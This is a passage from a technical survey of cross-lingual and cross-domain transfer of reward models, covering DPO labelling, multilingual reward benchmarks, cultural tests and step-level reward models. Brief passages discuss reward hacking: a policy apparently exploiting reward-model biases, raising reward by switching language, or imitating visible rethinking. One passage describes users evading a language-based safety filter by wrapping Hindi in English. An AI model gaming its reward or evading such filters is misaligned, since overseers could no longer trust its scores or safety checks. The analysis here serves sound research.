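- The language's share of the pretraining data did not match the ranking. Nor did the amount of fine-tuning or preference data.
- Similarity between languages did not help. They tested 123 grammatical and phonological features from a standard database, comparing win rates for pairs that share a feature with those for pairs that don't. Four were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would give about six, and none survived a correction for the number of tests.
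- Russian was a poor source, and the only language of the six not written in Latin script, but one language can't establish a pattern.
- The distance that training moved the policy did not explain the win rates. PPO barely moved the Russian policies at all (a KL divergence of 0.15 at most), so their win rates near 52% say little about the reward models.
- The reward model's own accuracy was almost useless as a guide, with the rank correlation of 0.1 mentioned earlier. The Turkish reward model was the most accurate in its own language but not the best source.

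With six languages, only a very strong relationship would have shown up, so these failures do little to rule out a real effect of, say, pretraining share. A reward model trained on English and German ratings together did about as well as one trained on English alone, which suggests that pooling languages is a safe way to avoid choosing one.

### Reward models as labellers for DPO

Hong and colleagues' DPO experiment uses the reward model only to choose the training pairs before training. They translated 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, an English preference dataset, into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote four answers to each prompt, and either the English-trained reward model or one trained in the prompt's language picked the best and worst. They then trained the same Qwen model on these pairs with DPO. For evaluation, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers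 to 805 translated prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's answers.

The policies trained on the English reward model's choices beat the original Qwen model in every language. They also beat the policies trained on the same-language reward model's choices in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and tied with them in Chinese. The size of the gain is less certain. The paper's introduction gives an average win-rate increase of 9.5% across the four languages, but its results section gives the largest gain as 9.3 percentage points, in Spanish. The two figures can't both be in percentage points, because an average can't exceed the largest value. They would be compatible if the 9.5% were a relative increase, such as a win rate rising from 40% to 43.8%.

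The tie in Chinese is surprising because the English-trained reward models were barely better than guessing on ordinary Chinese chat, where the Chinese-trained ones picked the better answer about 70% of the time. AlpacaEval, the source of the test prompts, consists mostly of such general requests. Perhaps the translated chat test is a poor measure, or choosing the best and worst of four answers requires less accuracy than judging between two close ones.

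Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) scaled up this approach in *CROCO*. Their reward model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, was built on the multilingual Qwen3 but trained only on English preference data. They translated 20,000 prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and had two policies, EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model, each write 64 answers to every prompt in every language. They used the highest-scoring of the 64 as the preferred answer. As the rejected answer, they used the one closest to two standard deviations below the mean score, because earlier work in English had found that the worst answer makes a less useful contrast.

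They reason that DPO only needs the responses to each prompt to be ranked correctly, so the English reward model's scores don't have to be comparable across languages. The scores were fairly comparable anyway. For EuroLLM, the average score differed between languages by at most 0.9, while the standard deviation within a language was about 6.

On open-ended prompts, with a Qwen3.6 model as judge and a correction for answer length, both policies beat their starting points in all seven languages. EuroLLM's win rates ranged from 53.8% in Danish to 58.4% in Dutch, and Aya's from 55.5% in English to 66.3% in Dutch. However, the judge comes from the same model family as the reward model's base, so the two may have similar biases. With Mistral's Magistral as judge, EuroLLM's win rates fell to between 51.1% and 56.9%, and Aya's fell below 50% in Danish (49.3%) and English (47.4%). Magistral is less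 accurate than the Qwen judge on a multilingual test of answer pairs (78.9% against 90.8%), and a noisy judge pulls every win rate towards 50%, so the true win rates are probably between the two sets of figures.

Gains on EuroEval, a set of reading, knowledge and reasoning tests, were small. EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings (seven languages, trained separately and together), with changes from −1.3 to +3.6 points. The paper's text reports improvements in 11 of 14 settings for Aya, but its results table shows 7, and no change exceeds 0.6 points. The method's main benefit here is that it largely preserved scores, whereas fine-tuning on translated example answers lowered Aya's by as much as 11.3 points.

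Some of the gain outside English comes from the policy itself, which transfers part of what it learns in one language to others, whichever reward model is used to choose the pairs. Zhang and colleagues also trained EuroLLM on English prompts and answers alone, and its scores in other languages changed by about as much as with translated prompts, except in Italian. Danish scores, for example, rose by 1.8 points with English pairs and 1.0 with Danish pairs. The policy trained on all seven languages also gained 0.2 to 0.5 points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, for which it had no training pairs.

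They also tried having the reward model score new answers during training, so that the policy optimised against it directly. In Danish, the one language they tried, EuroLLM ended within 0.2 points of its starting score, whereas training on fixed pairs raised it by about 0.6. They suspect that the policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases. If so, using an English-trained reward model for a Danish policy protects less against such exploitation than the mismatch account suggests. But a difference of about half a point in one language, with fewer samples per prompt, is weak evidence for either view.

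### Scoring foreign answers against English prompts

As the DPO formula implies, a policy that has already gone through DPO contains a usable reward model. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, used this to avoid training a separate reward model. They started with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters that had gone through DPO on English data only. To score a German answer y to a prompt, they computed

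score = β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] − α · (length of y)

where π is the model after English DPO, π₀ is the model before it, and α is set separately for each language so that preferred answers are not systematically longer than rejected ones. The unusual part is x. Instead of the German prompt, they used its English original, with an added instruction to answer in German. The score then measures how much English preference training raised the probability of this German answer to an English request.

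They checked the method on 100 answer pairs per language, treating GPT-4o's choice as correct. The table gives the share of pairs on which each method agreed with GPT-4o.

| Method | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, original answer | 71 | 61 | 62 | 67 | 69 |
| Translated prompt, original answer | 71 | 56 | 57 | 54 | 57 |
| English prompt, answer translated into English | 71 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 48 |
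| Separate reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 65 | 62 | 61 | 62 | 63 |

Each figure has a margin of error of nearly ten points, so small differences mean little, though consistent ones are more convincing. Putting the prompt in English helped in all four other languages, by 5 to 13 points. Translating the answer into English reduced accuracy to chance. Wu and colleagues had much better results from translating training labels, perhaps because they used a dedicated translation system rather than a language model, or because errors in the answer being judged matter more than errors spread over thousands of training examples. *mR3* offers some support for the prompt result. It compares judges given instructions in English with judges given them in the language of the answers, and English worked best.

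Yang and colleagues then had the policy write ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts per language, used the score to pick the best and worst for DPO, and repeated the cycle once with the improved policy. The average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo over the five languages rose from 13.7% to 26.4%, or from 12.3% to 18.2% with a correction for length. About half of the raw gain therefore came with longer answers, which grew by a third despite the penalty. Training with the translated-prompt score instead produced gains after one round that ranged from about four points in French to almost nothing in German. With answers translated into English, training made the policy worse in every language except English.

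Neither this study nor *CROCO* trained a comparable reward model on labels in the target languages. Their results show that English preference labels can improve answers in other languages, but not whether labels in those languages would work better.

### Languages the model knows poorly

The gains shrink or disappear in languages with little pretraining text. With Yang and colleagues' method, the raw win rate rose from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai and from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

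Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, designed a method partly for this situation. They translated 3,000 English preference pairs into each target language with a GPT-5 model, and gave the policy four answers to every target-language prompt, ranked in a fixed order:

1. the preferred answer in the target language
2. the preferred answer in English
3. the rejected answer in the target language
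4. the rejected answer in English

Ordinary DPO compares two answers at a time. The paper's loss makes the same kind of comparison for all six pairs of four answers, and gives more weight to pairs whose order matters more to the overall ranking. Ranking a good English answer above a bad Korean one teaches the policy that quality matters more than language, while ranking a good Korean answer above a good English one discourages it from replying in English.

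They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5 compared their answers with those of the same models after supervised fine-tuning only. The table gives length-corrected win rates, first for ordinary DPO on the same translated data and then for the ranking method.

| Language | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 57.8 / 64.2 | 60.2 / 62.5 | 55.7 / 62.8 |
| Indonesian | 57.9 / 63.8 | 59.2 / 68.0 | 56.0 / 66.8 |
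| Korean | 54.3 / 63.0 | 65.0 / 68.5 | 51.5 / 62.9 |
| Swahili | 38.6 / 44.1 | 46.2 / 61.8 | 28.0 / 50.8 |
| Bengali | 34.9 / 37.5 | 34.8 / 53.9 | 24.6 / 48.7 |

Ordinary DPO on translated English preferences made all three models worse in Swahili and Bengali, in some cases much worse. The ranking method did better for every model and language, but its win rate was below 50% for Llama 2 in both languages and for Mistral in Bengali. Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the models being too weak in the language for preference training to be stable. The results for Llama 3 fit that explanation. Trained on the same pairs with the ranking method, Llama 3 had a win rate of 53.9% in Bengali, compared with 37.5% for the older Llama 2.

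*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) describes the same difficulty in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, using nine base models. As with EuroLLM above, much of the improvement from training in one language carried over to others. For Swahili and Telugu, however, transfer from other languages was less effective, and training in the language itself helped more.

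## Tests of existing reward models in many languages

Developers often use an existing reward model instead of training their own, and most of these models were trained on English preference data. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 23 models judge answers in other languages. The results show how much accuracy these models lose outside English, and on which questions. Unlike Hong and colleagues' controlled comparison, the test can't isolate the effect of the labels' language, because the models differ in size, base model and training data.

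### How the benchmark works

Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate to translate RewardBench into 23 languages, apparently counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. They removed items that make little sense outside English, such as a request for two rhymes for "moon", and some programming questions that machine translation garbles. This left 2,869 of the 2,985 pairs, and half of the remaining pairs are reasoning questions.

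They also added 800 pairs of translations between English and either German or Chinese, which human translators had already rated. Each easy pair compares the best and worst of five translations, and each hard pair compares two of the remaining three.

The 23 models are of three kinds:

- Four are reward models with a score output.
- Five are policies trained with DPO, which contain an implicit reward of the kind that Yang and colleagues used.
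- Fourteen are ordinary language models prompted as judges. The prompt names the language of the question and asks for a short explanation, followed by a verdict for one answer or the other.

### Losses outside English

On average, the prompted judges scored about 3% lower than on the English RewardBench, and the worst of them scored 6% lower. The other two kinds of reward model scored more than 8% lower on average and more than 13% lower at worst. Model size may explain part of this difference, since the largest judge has 104 billion parameters and none of the other nine models has more than 13 billion.

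The table shows the points lost in each category by the ten models with the highest multilingual scores. Seven are prompted judges, two have a score output and one is a DPO policy. The last column gives the paper's published averages, which differ by up to 0.2 points from the averages of its rows.

| Category | Seven prompted judges | Other three models | All ten, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
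| Chat | 1.7 | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Hard chat | 6.1 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Safety | 4.4 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| Reasoning | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Most of the difference between the three scoring models and the judges comes from ordinary chat, where the scoring models lost ten times as much. Hong and colleagues' English-trained reward models had the same weakness on Chinese chat. Neither study identifies the cause. A plausible guess is that scores learned from English data depend partly on features of English chat style that translation weakens, whereas translating a proof into Hindi doesn't change whether it is correct.

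For *CROCO*, Zhang and colleagues used a newer, English-trained reward model that outputs a score. It averaged 88.2% over the 23 languages, against 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge in the 2024 audit. Their Qwen judge did even better, but outputting a score doesn't seem to be a great disadvantage in itself. A strong multilingual base model may matter more.

The models ranked differently on the translation pairs. GPT-4o came first with 82.5%, but the fourth-best model, at 80.0%, was a 7-billion-parameter model that outputs scores and had reached only 67.3% on the translated RewardBench. Most models did better on translations from English than on translations into English. Even the best judges, which were right on 87% to 98% of the easy pairs, were right on only 61% to 84% of the hard ones.

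### Which languages suffer most

Averaged over all the models, accuracy was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%). Some individual models varied far more. Tülu 2.5, a 13-billion-parameter model that outputs a score, ranged from 56.3% in Hindi to 75.2% in Portuguese, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language.

Gureja and colleagues grouped the languages by available data, script and family. Models did better in languages with more text and data available and in those written in Latin or Cyrillic script. They also did better in Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan languages (about 67.5%) than in Afro-Asiatic and Turkic ones (about 62.5%). These patterns are hard to separate. The family averages are also weak evidence about whole families, because Chinese is the only Sino-Tibetan language in the set and Turkish the only Turkic one.

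At least for Tülu, a language's script seems to matter in addition to the amount of data available. The model scored 74.0% on Dutch and 75.2% on Portuguese, which use the Latin script, but only 56.3% on Hindi and 57.7% on Persian, which don't, although all four languages belong to the same resource class. It scored 66.8% on Indonesian, which is in a lower resource class but uses the Latin script.

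Some of the loss in accuracy comes from how the test was translated. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB, a weaker open translation system, accuracy dropped by one to three points, with GPT-4 Turbo's falling from 83.5% to 81.2%. They did not try human translations, which might have raised scores above those with Google Translate.

Hong and colleagues ran a smaller test, using their own translations of RewardBench, on two reward models that output scores (ArmoRM and OffsetBias) and two prompted judges.

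| Model | English | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 71.5 | 69.6 |
| OffsetBias, 8B | 89.4 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 74.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 80.4 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 72.1 |
| Self-Taught Llama, 70B | 90.0 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 74.1 |

ArmoRM scored 20.8 points lower in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o's drop was smaller, at 14.6 points, partly because its English score was lower. ArmoRM was trained on more than 550,000 examples, but its scores in English, Korean and Chinese are within a point of those of Hong and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which was trained on 86,000 English pairs. The base models differ, so this isn't a clean test of data size, but it gives no evidence that more English data closes the gap.

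GPT-4o scored 72.1% in Chinese in one audit and 79.8% in the other. The audits used different translations and averaged the categories differently, and Gureja and colleagues removed the untranslatable items. A difference of nearly eight points from such choices is larger than the average loss that Gureja and colleagues measured for prompted judges, so small differences between languages on any one translated test deserve little weight.

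### English-only judges against multilingual ones

*mR3* compares judges that start from the same base models. The R3 judges learned only from English examples, while the mR3 judges learned from examples in 72 languages. The table shows accuracy for the judges built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and for the base model without judge training. MM-Eval is a multilingual test of judges, and IndoPref is a set of Indonesian preferences.

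| Test | Untrained | English only (R3) | 72 languages (mR3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (English) | 89.7 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| M-RewardBench (23 languages) | 88.5 | 88.1 | 89.2 |
| MM-Eval (18 languages) | 84.3 | 84.0 | 86.1 |
| IndoPref (Indonesian) | 73.2 | 72.7 | 74.1 |

The English-only judge leads on the English test by 0.2 points, less than the variation between repeated runs, and trails by one to two points on the other three. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, it also trails in English, by about two points. The multilingual judges had far more training data (100,000 examples against 4,000 or 14,000), so their advantage can't be attributed entirely to training in more languages.

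The comparison with Qwen3 before its training as a judge is more informative. English training added 1.3 points in English. In the other languages, the trained model scored 0.3 to 0.6 points lower than the original, a difference that is mostly noise. This is weak evidence that transfer failed, because English training had little left to add. The original model already picked the better answer 88.5% of the time across 23 languages. That ability can't have come from R3's labels, but it could have come from pretraining or earlier instruction tuning.

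### Same accuracy, different mistakes

A model can be equally accurate in two languages and be right about different items in each. Cohen's kappa measures this by comparing how often two sets of verdicts agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 pairs in English and on 80 of their Indonesian translations. If its mistakes in the two languages were unrelated, it would be right in both on 64 pairs and wrong in both on 4, so chance agreement is 68%. If the 20 mistakes in each language fall on the same pairs, agreement is 100% and κ is 1. If only 12 pairs are wrong in both languages, 72 are right in both, so agreement is 84% and κ is 0.5, although accuracy is still 80% in each language.

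A reward model that applied one standard of quality to every language should make the same mistakes in all of them, apart from those due to translation, so its κ between English and any other language should be close to 1. None of the models that Gureja and colleagues tested came close to that, and accuracy was a poor guide to consistency. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, was more accurate across languages than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 (76.6% against 71.8%) but less consistent. Most of the disagreements between languages were in chat. Judgments were more consistent on safety and reasoning, where there is usually a checkable right answer.

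In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) ran a similar test with five prompted judges, five tasks and 25 languages. They measured agreement between languages with Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two raters, and treated each language as a rater. The judges had to say whether the dataset's own reference answers were correct, so the right verdict was always yes. The average κ was about 0.3. Consistency was lowest in languages with little training data, and neither larger models nor extra multilingual training reliably improved it.

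Some of these low κ values occur despite high agreement between languages. GPT-3.5 had a κ of only 0.14 on a question-answering task, but it accepted 97.7% of the reference answers, so chance agreement was already 95.4%. Its verdicts in any two languages therefore agreed about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest κ in the study, 0.54, on a summarisation task, where the same calculation gives only 79% agreement. Llama 3.3 was more clearly inconsistent on the question-answering task, with a κ of 0.07 and about 69% agreement.

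A judge can be consistent without being accurate. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), the base judge was most consistent on a set of knowledge questions (κ of 0.55), where it was right 56% of the time. It was most accurate at choosing the ending of a story (74%), where κ was 0.24. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a study in which a judge's agreement with human raters averaged 0.49 when it compared two answers and 0.31 when it graded one at a time. Agreement was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

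### Same answer, different score

A reward model trained on pairs can still score one language higher than another. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found such offsets in four reward models and four prompted judges, using the parallel items in RewardBench and M-RewardBench. The same answer tended to score higher in languages with less text online. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were near the top, and English, French, Italian and Spanish near the bottom. For the reward models, a language's average score had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

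Pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether a reward model gives higher scores in one language than in another. Zhou and colleagues set one threshold for all languages, at the median score, and counted the answers above it. For one Skywork reward model, 23% of the English answers to safety questions scored above the threshold, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian answers. The model's pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. One of the questions was why free speech leads to hate speech. The model ranked the two answers correctly in both languages, but the worse one scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

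Such an offset does not affect the ranking of answers in a single language, but it matters for a safety filter that uses one threshold for all languages and for a policy that can raise its reward by switching language. Scores in *CROCO* were fairly comparable across languages, but *CROCO* tested only European languages in Latin script, most of which are in the low-scoring group here.

Correcting each language's scores by a fixed amount closed about 61% of the gap in acceptance rates. The correction requires software that identifies the language, and users can fool it. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, a standard tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Applying the English threshold to such prompts raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 75%.

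Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain. They measured uncertainty as the total surprise of an answer, the sum of the negative log-probabilities that the reward model's base model gave its tokens. Averaged by language, total surprise had a correlation of 0.81 with the scores. But the surprise per token was nearly the same in every language, so most of the variation in the total comes from the number of tokens. Tokenisers split text in less familiar languages into more pieces. The correlation could therefore equally reflect a preference for answers with more tokens, which would be a surface cue like the ones in the earlier experiments. Measures that don't involve token probabilities support the uncertainty account, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.73. Within a single language, though, more surprising chat answers mostly scored lower,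 and language still predicted scores after they controlled for surprise.

M-RewardBench's text came from Google Translate, although it has been described as professionally translated by people. Some of the score differences may come from reward models reacting to machine-translated prose.

### When speakers prefer different answers

M-RewardBench takes its correct answers from the English original. A reward model that perfectly reproduced English-speaking annotators' preferences would therefore score 100% in every language. One that had learned Indonesian speakers' preferences would lose marks wherever those speakers disagree with the English-speaking annotators. The items removed for being tied to English would have been among the most likely to show such disagreements. *Lost in Translation* (2026) has the same limitation because it translates an existing benchmark into 25 languages to test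 judges of text and images.

Gureja and colleagues had native speakers check a sample of the translated pairs. The speakers at first agreed with the English label on 84% of the Hindi pairs, 87% of the Indonesian and 80% of the Spanish. After filtering and revision, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. Most of the disagreements were on safety questions, where annotators had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these as annotation errors and conferred with the annotators. That is reasonable for checking a translation, but cultures may also differ on when an assistant should refuse. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that native speakers sometimes reversed the English preference, and that the benchmark does not test for such reversals.

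Prompted judges matched the native speakers' ratings that Whitehouse and colleagues collected less well than human annotators did.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test built around cultural differences. It has 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each with its own language, and four subjects: everyday knowledge, values, safety and language use such as idioms. The questions on values come from the World Values Survey, an international survey of public opinion. For each prompt, a strong language model wrote the correct answer using a reference text about the right culture, and other models wrote three wrong answers using references about the wrong culture. The reward model has to pick the correct answer from the four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

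The best model, a prompted Qwen3 judge with 235 billion parameters, averaged 76.5%. Seven of the top ten models were prompted judges, and the other three output a score. Those three did best in English, where they reached 74.9% to 77.5%, compared with 71.5% for the best judge. In Vietnamese they reached only 64.3% to 69.9%, compared with 78.4% for the best judge. This pattern would be expected if the three models had learned something specific to English-speaking culture from mostly English labels, although their base models also differ. Values were the hardest subject and varied most between cultures, and safety was the easiest.

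Speakers did not choose CARB's correct answers themselves. Three annotators checked 200 sets per culture and agreed with the labels more than 80% of the time, so the answers are at least acceptable to reviewers. But a model could also score well by recognising which answer is off topic or came from a weaker writer.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues then trained policies against 17 different reward models and tested the policies on cultural knowledge. A reward model's accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while its accuracy on CARB explained more than 60%. CARB had an advantage because it covers material similar to the tests, but the low figure for M-RewardBench suggests that its scores are a poor guide to how a reward model will handle questions whose answers vary by place.

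They also altered answers in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish to see what changed the scores. The best reward models' scores shifted most when the cultural content changed, while the weaker models' scores shifted more when the same content was rephrased, translated or stripped of the culture's name.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues retrained RM-R1, an existing 7-billion-parameter judge, on a mixture that included their own cultural data, and tested it on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB and M-RewardBench. Its CARB score rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, while its M-RewardBench score rose only from 77.8% to 79.2%. Preference data seems to matter far more for culturally specific judgements than for the general ones in M-RewardBench, a translated benchmark, though some of the CARB gain may come from learning how this kind of test is built.

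## Transfer between tasks, subjects and standards of judgement

Transfer between tasks or subjects, like transfer between languages, sometimes changes only the material being judged and sometimes also changes the standard of judgement. A correct proof is still correct after translation, but the better answer to a question about values may differ between cultures. Similarly, when a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts is used on summaries of news articles, a good summary is still one that is accurate and covers the main points. When a reward model trained to prefer helpful answers is used to pick harmless ones, the standard changes and may favour the opposite answer.

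If the source and target share a standard of judgement, low accuracy in the target means the reward model has failed to carry over what it learned, but if the standards differ, it may mean the model carried this over very well.

### New material, same standard

In an early test of transfer, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on them. They then used these models to judge summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, without training on any news labels. The smaller model agreed with the labellers 62.4% of the time and the larger one 66.5%, close to the 66.9% agreement between two labellers. The reward models also predicted people's choices on news better than the automatic measures did, including summary length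 and word overlap with a reference summary.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" trained a policy against a reward model on Reddit posts alone, then tested it on news articles. Labellers rated its summaries almost as highly as those of a same-size model fine-tuned on the articles' reference summaries, although they were about half as long. The result is weaker than it sounds because labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary.

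Length accounts for part of the reward model's behaviour. When labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' study made small edits to improve summaries, the larger model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model's rate fell to 62.6%, against 76.4% for people. But when the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time, which a rule based on length couldn't do.

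In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied a case where people can check only easy problems, so a reward model has to judge difficult ones without labels. They used MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty, and trained only on labels for levels 1 to 3. Their main reward models scored each step of a solution for correctness.

The reward models helped when used to weight the votes of many sampled solutions, more so on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier levels. With 1,024 samples per problem, a 34-billion-parameter policy solved 52.5% of 500 test problems. A plain majority vote over 256 samples solved between 43% and 46%, depending on the training data.

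The reinforcement-learning results are less convincing. The table shows accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter policy, again with labels from levels 1 to 3 only.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond example solutions | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| PPO on easy problems, rewarded for correct final answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| PPO on all problems, with the step-level reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
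| DPO on easy problems, with the step-level reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| DPO on all problems, with the step-level reward model | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |

The best overall score, 34.0%, beat the 33.0% of an earlier policy trained with labels from every level, but almost all of the improvement was on easy problems. Judging by the three columns, about 260 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the 1.1-point gain on hard problems amounts to three more solved. DPO reached the same scores without any hard problems in its training data, and adding them lowered its scores. The re-ranking results are therefore better evidence that the reward models could judge hard solutions.

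Sun and colleagues found a similar effect in programming, using a reward model that judged whole programs and was trained on labels only for introductory problems. A 34-billion-parameter policy passed every test on 6.0% of interview-level problems when it wrote one program, and on 10.7% when the reward model chose one of sixteen. On competition problems, the share solved rose from 1% to 3%.

### Steps of reasoning, from mathematics to other subjects

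Since 2025, much of the work on transfer between subjects has used step-level reward models. These models predict the probability that each step of a solution is correct, and are trained with a cross-entropy loss on right-or-wrong labels. A solution's score is often that of its lowest-scoring step, because one error can invalidate the rest.

Developers often let each sampled solution vote for its final answer, with its score as the weight. Suppose three solutions scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 give answer A, and two scored 0.9 and 0.8 give answer B. A wins a plain vote by three to two, but B wins the weighted vote by 1.7 to 0.8. If the scores are uninformative, the weighted vote does about as well as the plain one, so its gain over a plain vote is a reasonable measure of transfer.

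Some loss occurs even within mathematics. *ProcessBench* is a benchmark of model-written solutions to problems from school level to olympiads, with each solution's steps marked by experts. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 on the easiest set, GSM8K, but 22.9 on one of the olympiad sets. This drop alone is weak evidence about transfer, because errors in olympiad solutions are harder to spot whatever the training labels. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that the questions can be harder than those in training, or the steps can come from a different language model that writes in an unfamiliar way. A new subject usually also requires different knowledge.

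*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models trained on mathematics on 14 college subjects, with up to 150 multiple-choice questions in each. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 solutions per question. The table gives the accuracy of an unweighted vote among these solutions, then the percentage points gained by weighting the votes with the scores from each of two reward models.

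| Subject | Plain vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Psychology | 61.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| All except mathematics | 56.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

The gains are smaller for subjects further from mathematics. With 150 questions, a gain of 0.7 points is one question, so the results for history and philosophy can't be distinguished from no transfer. Even the 4.8-point gain in mathematics is only about seven questions.

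Zeng and colleagues then trained a reward model, VersaPRM, on about 84,000 solutions to questions from all 14 subjects. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was given the correct answer and marked the first wrong step in each solution. In law, VersaPRM gained 7.9 points over a plain vote, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gained 1.3. These votes probably used more solutions than those in the table.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether VersaPRM had only learned the format of these questions. They trained one model on the mathematics part of the new data and another on a random mixture of the same size. The model trained on the mixture did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics, so the variety of subjects mattered.

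The base model, as well as the labels, may contribute to the poor transfer to law. Zeng and colleagues found that, after the same multi-subject training, a reward model built from a mathematics-specialised Qwen model did worse than one built from a general Llama model. They attribute this to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge. A reward model can hardly detect a false statement about contract law if its base model doesn't know contract law. The same limitation may partly explain Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's weakness outside mathematics.

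If reward models transfer poorly because they lack knowledge of each subject, one remedy is to train them to judge a property that depends less on that knowledge. *ContextPRM* (2025) trains a step-level model to judge whether a step follows coherently from its context, instead of whether it is correct in isolation. It reports consistent gains outside mathematics and strong transfer even when the training data came from a single subject. But a coherent argument can start from a false premise, so coherence can't fully replace correctness as a standard.

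Transfer from mathematics to programming looks much better. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one step-level model on mathematics and one on code, both from a general 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used each to choose among four or eight programs from three policies on four programming benchmarks. The mathematics-trained model did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, worse in two and tied in two. On average, the mathematics-trained model scored 2.7 points above a majority vote, and the code-trained model scored 1.8 points above it.

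Mathematics labels aren't necessarily better than code labels for judging code. The mathematics labels came partly from people, and Chen and colleagues kept only the steps on which several language models agreed about the error. For code, language models wrote both the reasoning and the labels. The code-trained model may therefore be a weak baseline, as Hong and colleagues' Korean-trained model was. The large base model's considerable knowledge of programming probably also helped.

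Chen and colleagues compared patterns of weight activation in the answers to find what the two subjects share. Mathematics and code answers chosen by the mathematics-trained model were more alike than unselected ones (similarity 30.95 against 26.75). In one example, answers in which the policy rethought its approach got higher scores. Rethinking may be a sign of careful work in any subject, but a policy could also learn to imitate it, and the similarity measure doesn't show whether the reward model responds to the careful work or to the visible habit.

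### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues also trained separate reward models on their helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the harmlessness comparisons, crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply, and training treated it as the worse one. The two sets of labels conflict over replies such as a bare refusal, which is nearly ideal for harmlessness but nearly useless for helpfulness. Each model scored far below 50% on the other set.

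To score well below chance, a model has to have learned something that reliably favours the wrong reply. Let p be the share of harmlessness pairs in which a helpfulness-trained model gives the more helpful reply the higher score, and let q be the share in which the more helpful reply is also the less harmful one. If p is the same whether or not the two qualities agree, the earlier formula for two independent judges gives the model's accuracy on harmlessness:

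pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

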